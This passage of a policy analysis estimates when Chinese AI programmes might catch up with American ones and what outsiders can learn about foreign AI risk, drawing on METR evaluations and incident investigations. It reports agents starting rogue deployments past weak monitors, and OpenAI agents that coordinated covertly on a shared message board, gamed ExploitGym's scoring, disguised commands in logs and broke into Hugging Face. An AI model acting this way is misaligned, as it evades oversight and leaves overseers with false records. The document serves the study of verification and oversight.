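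Changes in computing can be converted into months. Suppose the computing used in leading training runs grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the world's total, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. Effective computing then grows 5.2-fold a year. If something cuts a programme's effective computing by a factor k, the delay in months is

12 × ln k ÷ ln 5.2.

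Of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies rent about 1 million from data centres abroad. If the American measures of November 2026 ended half of this rental, k would be about 1.2 and the delay would be about a month and a half. If they ended all of it, the delay would be about three months.

Algorithmic progress could move the date three months in either direction. Chinese developers might find or learn of methods that made them 1.5 times as efficient as the trend predicts, which would bring the date forward. If American companies instead kept more of their methods secret, Chinese developers might fall behind the trend by the same factor, which would delay it.

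The effect of copying models through distillation is disputed. Anthropic argues that stopping distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories' published research shows genuine innovation (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). The table allows up to three months for the effect of distillation. Combined with the largest loss of computing, this would lengthen a six-month lag to 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range.

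| Assumption | Earliest (months) | Central (months) | Latest (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag between releases | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Time the developer holds the model back | −3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Lost access to chips abroad | 0 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Spread of algorithms | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Less copying of American models | 0 | +1 | +3 |

The central figures add up to 7.5 months, which gives a date of mid-July 2027. Adding up the "earliest" column gives a date two months before the American result, and the "latest" column gives May 2028, but either would require every assumption to be off in the same direction. If the assumptions are independent, it is better to square the distance between each row's central and earliest figures, add the squares and take the square root, then do the same with the latest figures. The resulting range runs from 4.5 months before the central date to about 5 months after it,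 or from the start of March to mid-December 2027. If each row is an 80 per cent range, the combined range is also roughly 80 per cent.

Most of these inputs are judgements, and they aren't entirely independent. Access to chips and copying both depend on how well the US government enforces its rules. Treating those two as correlated makes the late end of the range about half a month later.

Of the factors in the table, the spread of algorithms matters most, because it can change the answer by six months. The lag can change it by five months, and the time a developer holds back its model can change it by two and a half.

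Theft of weights could matter even more. A Chinese agency that copied the OpenAI model on 1 December would gain the ability that day, seven and a half months before the central date, provided it had enough chips to run the model. A 10 per cent chance of such a theft makes the central date only about two weeks earlier, but it moves the early end of the 80 per cent range from March 2027 to 1 December 2026. The early end therefore depends mostly on computer security at American companies, which can't be judged from satellite images of Chinese data centres.

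An earlier case offers a rough check. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could build complete attacks on software by itself. Without the later American measures, the same method would have predicted that a Chinese developer would match it five months later, in September. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and must have had it before then. The actual date would have been well within the predicted range, but some weeks earlier than predicted. One case does not justify changing the method, but it is a reason to take the early half of the range seriously.

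Beijing has a harder problem because it is estimating the leader's capability and has no more advanced programme to compare it with. It can start from the best American models on sale and assume that the laboratories are one to three months ahead of them. American models had been gaining nearly 60 points a month on CAISI's scale. At that rate, a model three months ahead would have about 2.7 times higher odds of solving a given task than the best one on sale, unless AI was speeding up the research.

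### Does Beijing want superhuman AI?

Chinese national programmes such as the "AI Plus" initiative aim to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Chan thinks this is Chinese policymakers' goal, whereas American officials often assume that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone.

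But Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. Anthropic goes further and describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so this account of Beijing's ambitions suits its business. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because a government can want the world's best AI industry without aiming for superhuman AI.

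Spending doesn't settle whether China is racing to AGI. Chinese companies may spend less because they have different goals or because they can't get enough chips and capital, and Chan gives both explanations. Beijing's use of its scarce chips would be more informative. If it diverted them from factories and online services to one enormous training run, the case that it is racing would be much stronger. By the formula above, doubling the computing in China's largest run would bring a given ability forward by about five months, minus the time it took to collect and connect the chips.

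A programme can reach catastrophic capability without aiming for AGI. A model that a company trained to write commercial software may also be good at finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid. The Chinese government's aims matter more for the risk of losing control of an AI system, because a government trying to build AI that improves itself takes on dangers that one installing AI in hospitals mostly avoids.

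### From capability to risk

A weaker model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards may be more dangerous than a very capable one whose developer guards it well and limits its use. Judging risk therefore requires evidence about safeguards, security against theft, the developer's own use of the model, and the intentions of whoever controls it.

Outsiders can test the safeguards of a released model. An independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Anthropic cites, found that the model failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. It is much harder for outsiders to see how a developer uses its own models internally. AI agents inside a company may be able to read its code, start jobs on its computers and help to train later models.

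METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents of this kind at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without the company's knowledge or control. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), they could start small ones at all four companies. A METR tester placed inside Anthropic found that agents had very broad permissions, that some cloud jobs were not monitored, and that the monitors were easy to fool. But the models were still too bad at other necessary steps to do meaningful damage.

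No Chinese developer took part in that exercise. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. These figures are better evidence of how open the laboratories are than of how safe their systems are.

Chinese research institutes publish more. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, released a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. It sets red lines that no model should cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed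 the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Concordia also began regular monitoring of Chinese and foreign models in late 2025. Such work can show a foreign government which dangers Chinese specialists take seriously, but not whether a particular company follows the framework.

American companies score only modestly better than Chinese ones in independent safety ratings. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded eight companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also got a D. The grades rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer would do badly.

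Anthropic's risk report is an example of American practice at its most detailed. It divides the argument that risk is low into numbered claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that known misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) is unlikely to do much harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger. A reader in Beijing can examine each claim separately, which is impossible with a bare statement that a model is safe.

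A published policy can change, however. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The critic also complains that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks, which Amodei considers ordinary business. Beijing had no say in either decision, and a foreign state that had relied on the earlier commitment would have had no remedy.

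### What access revealed at Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR unusually good access, so METR's reviews are a useful test of how much an evaluator can learn with access. In June 2026 METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged, partly from trends and from information Anthropic supplied, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

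In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

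This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Still, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign analyst with only the public version would have been too reassured.

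Anthropic opened up further on 15 October, when it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, as well as company hardware and office space. Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were still very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published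 the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger. Two countries could similarly disagree about whether a programme had crossed a treaty threshold, with much less evidence and more at stake.

Anthropic's case that its models pose little risk appears to have become harder to accept as the models have improved. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the company's February report, METR did not think the evidence adequately supported the claim that risk was very low. The two reviews cover different dangers, so the trend is only suggestive.

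Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to judge Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, that some of its people have close social ties to employees of those companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Benton (2026) describes an upcoming move from Anthropic to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Experience inside a company helps an evaluator know where to look, but Beijing could reasonably ask whether an American group with these connections would recognise or report the worst problems.

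In October, METR's investigators could not rule out misalignment even after reading Anthropic's internal report, so an American analyst who has only a Chinese company's press releases certainly can't. The analyst can use public tests, chip counts and release dates to partly reproduce the argument that a model's abilities are too limited to cause a catastrophe. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and the analyst has little other evidence.

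### What Beijing could learn from the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, giving Beijing unintended evidence of how far American safety claims could be trusted. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the break-in happened.

On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit known flaws in software. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but these agents found that they could leave one another messages in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

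Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the "flags", the pieces of data that proved success. They wrongly believed the scoring system would also read the record of their actions to check how they had obtained the flags. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, who looked for ways to fool the scoring system or alter the records. On 11 July this led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. They seem to have been more interested in how the scoring system worked than in stealing answers.

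This incident would give Beijing good reason to doubt other claims that a developer's test environment is sealed. Beijing could also conclude that testing one agent at a time understates what these systems can do, because the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. It would be wrong to treat the incident as an attack by the American government or as proof that every American safety claim is false.

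The agents' tampering with records is also worrying for verification. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised one command as another in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. All the cases they saw were small. But many inspection schemes rely on a developer's logs, and in this case even an honest developer could have unknowingly handed over false ones.

The investigation gives Beijing some reason for confidence. OpenAI let outsiders work on its premises for six days in total and shared more than a thousand complete records with them. They took no payment, although they received about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI chose the dates and questions they could investigate and could redact private information. The investigation did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. If OpenAI's agents could get into its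 systems, a foreign intelligence service might too, which is a reason to assume a nonzero chance of theft in the worked example.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. METR has since called for investigations into what causes such behaviour. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged it and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

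Anthropic's incidents show that an honest disclosure can be incomplete. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records. While gathering material for METR in August, it found records that the search had missed, including some from a fourth incident in January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

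A Chinese analyst who read the July announcement would have had a truthful account that left out a quarter of the known cases. Developers can also change their explanations even when the facts stay the same. Anthropic sent Congress a letter that, Mowshowitz reports, put the incidents down to the faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked it back.

The Chinese government learns about American AI failures from company reports, departing employees and congressional hearings. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed the Hugging Face attack and similar problems across the industry, and anyone in China can read it. The U.S. government gets much less information of this kind from China. An analyst who only counted published incidents would therefore judge the more open programme to be more dangerous.

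### Can outsiders put limits on the risk?

Pessimists argue that nobody can assess catastrophic risk in a foreign programme from outside. Even with access to Anthropic's models, METR couldn't set an upper limit on their abilities with its tests. A model's behaviour in a test may not reveal its aims, and a foreign state can hide both the model and the records. Warning signs may also become rarer. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A more capable group of agents might not have left a message board to find.

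The opposing view is that a government can make useful decisions without ruling out every possibility. Besides private access, METR (2026) uses public information about how well AI performs in the real world, and "noteworthy absences of evidence", to judge what agents can do. A foreign analyst can use both of these public sources, though an absence means less in a country where companies publish little. The analyst can also use released models to establish a firm minimum for the programme's capability, whatever officials in either country say.

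Upper limits are weaker but still useful, at least for a programme that is behind. China would fall later than a well-made range only if it were unlucky in every respect or hid something very large. It could have matched Zero Energy already only with stolen weights or a major discovery. Both are real possibilities, and an estimate can give them a probability. Beijing can't set as good an upper limit on American capability, because it has no release date from a more advanced programme to measure from and the Americans may be keeping their newest methods secret.

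The pessimists are right that outsiders can say little about misalignment, safeguards on internal models or intent. Outsiders can still say that a model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its aims. For the ability in the worked example, that reassurance could stop applying at any time between March and December 2027. A government that wants better evidence about the other side's internal models would need to have negotiated access by then.
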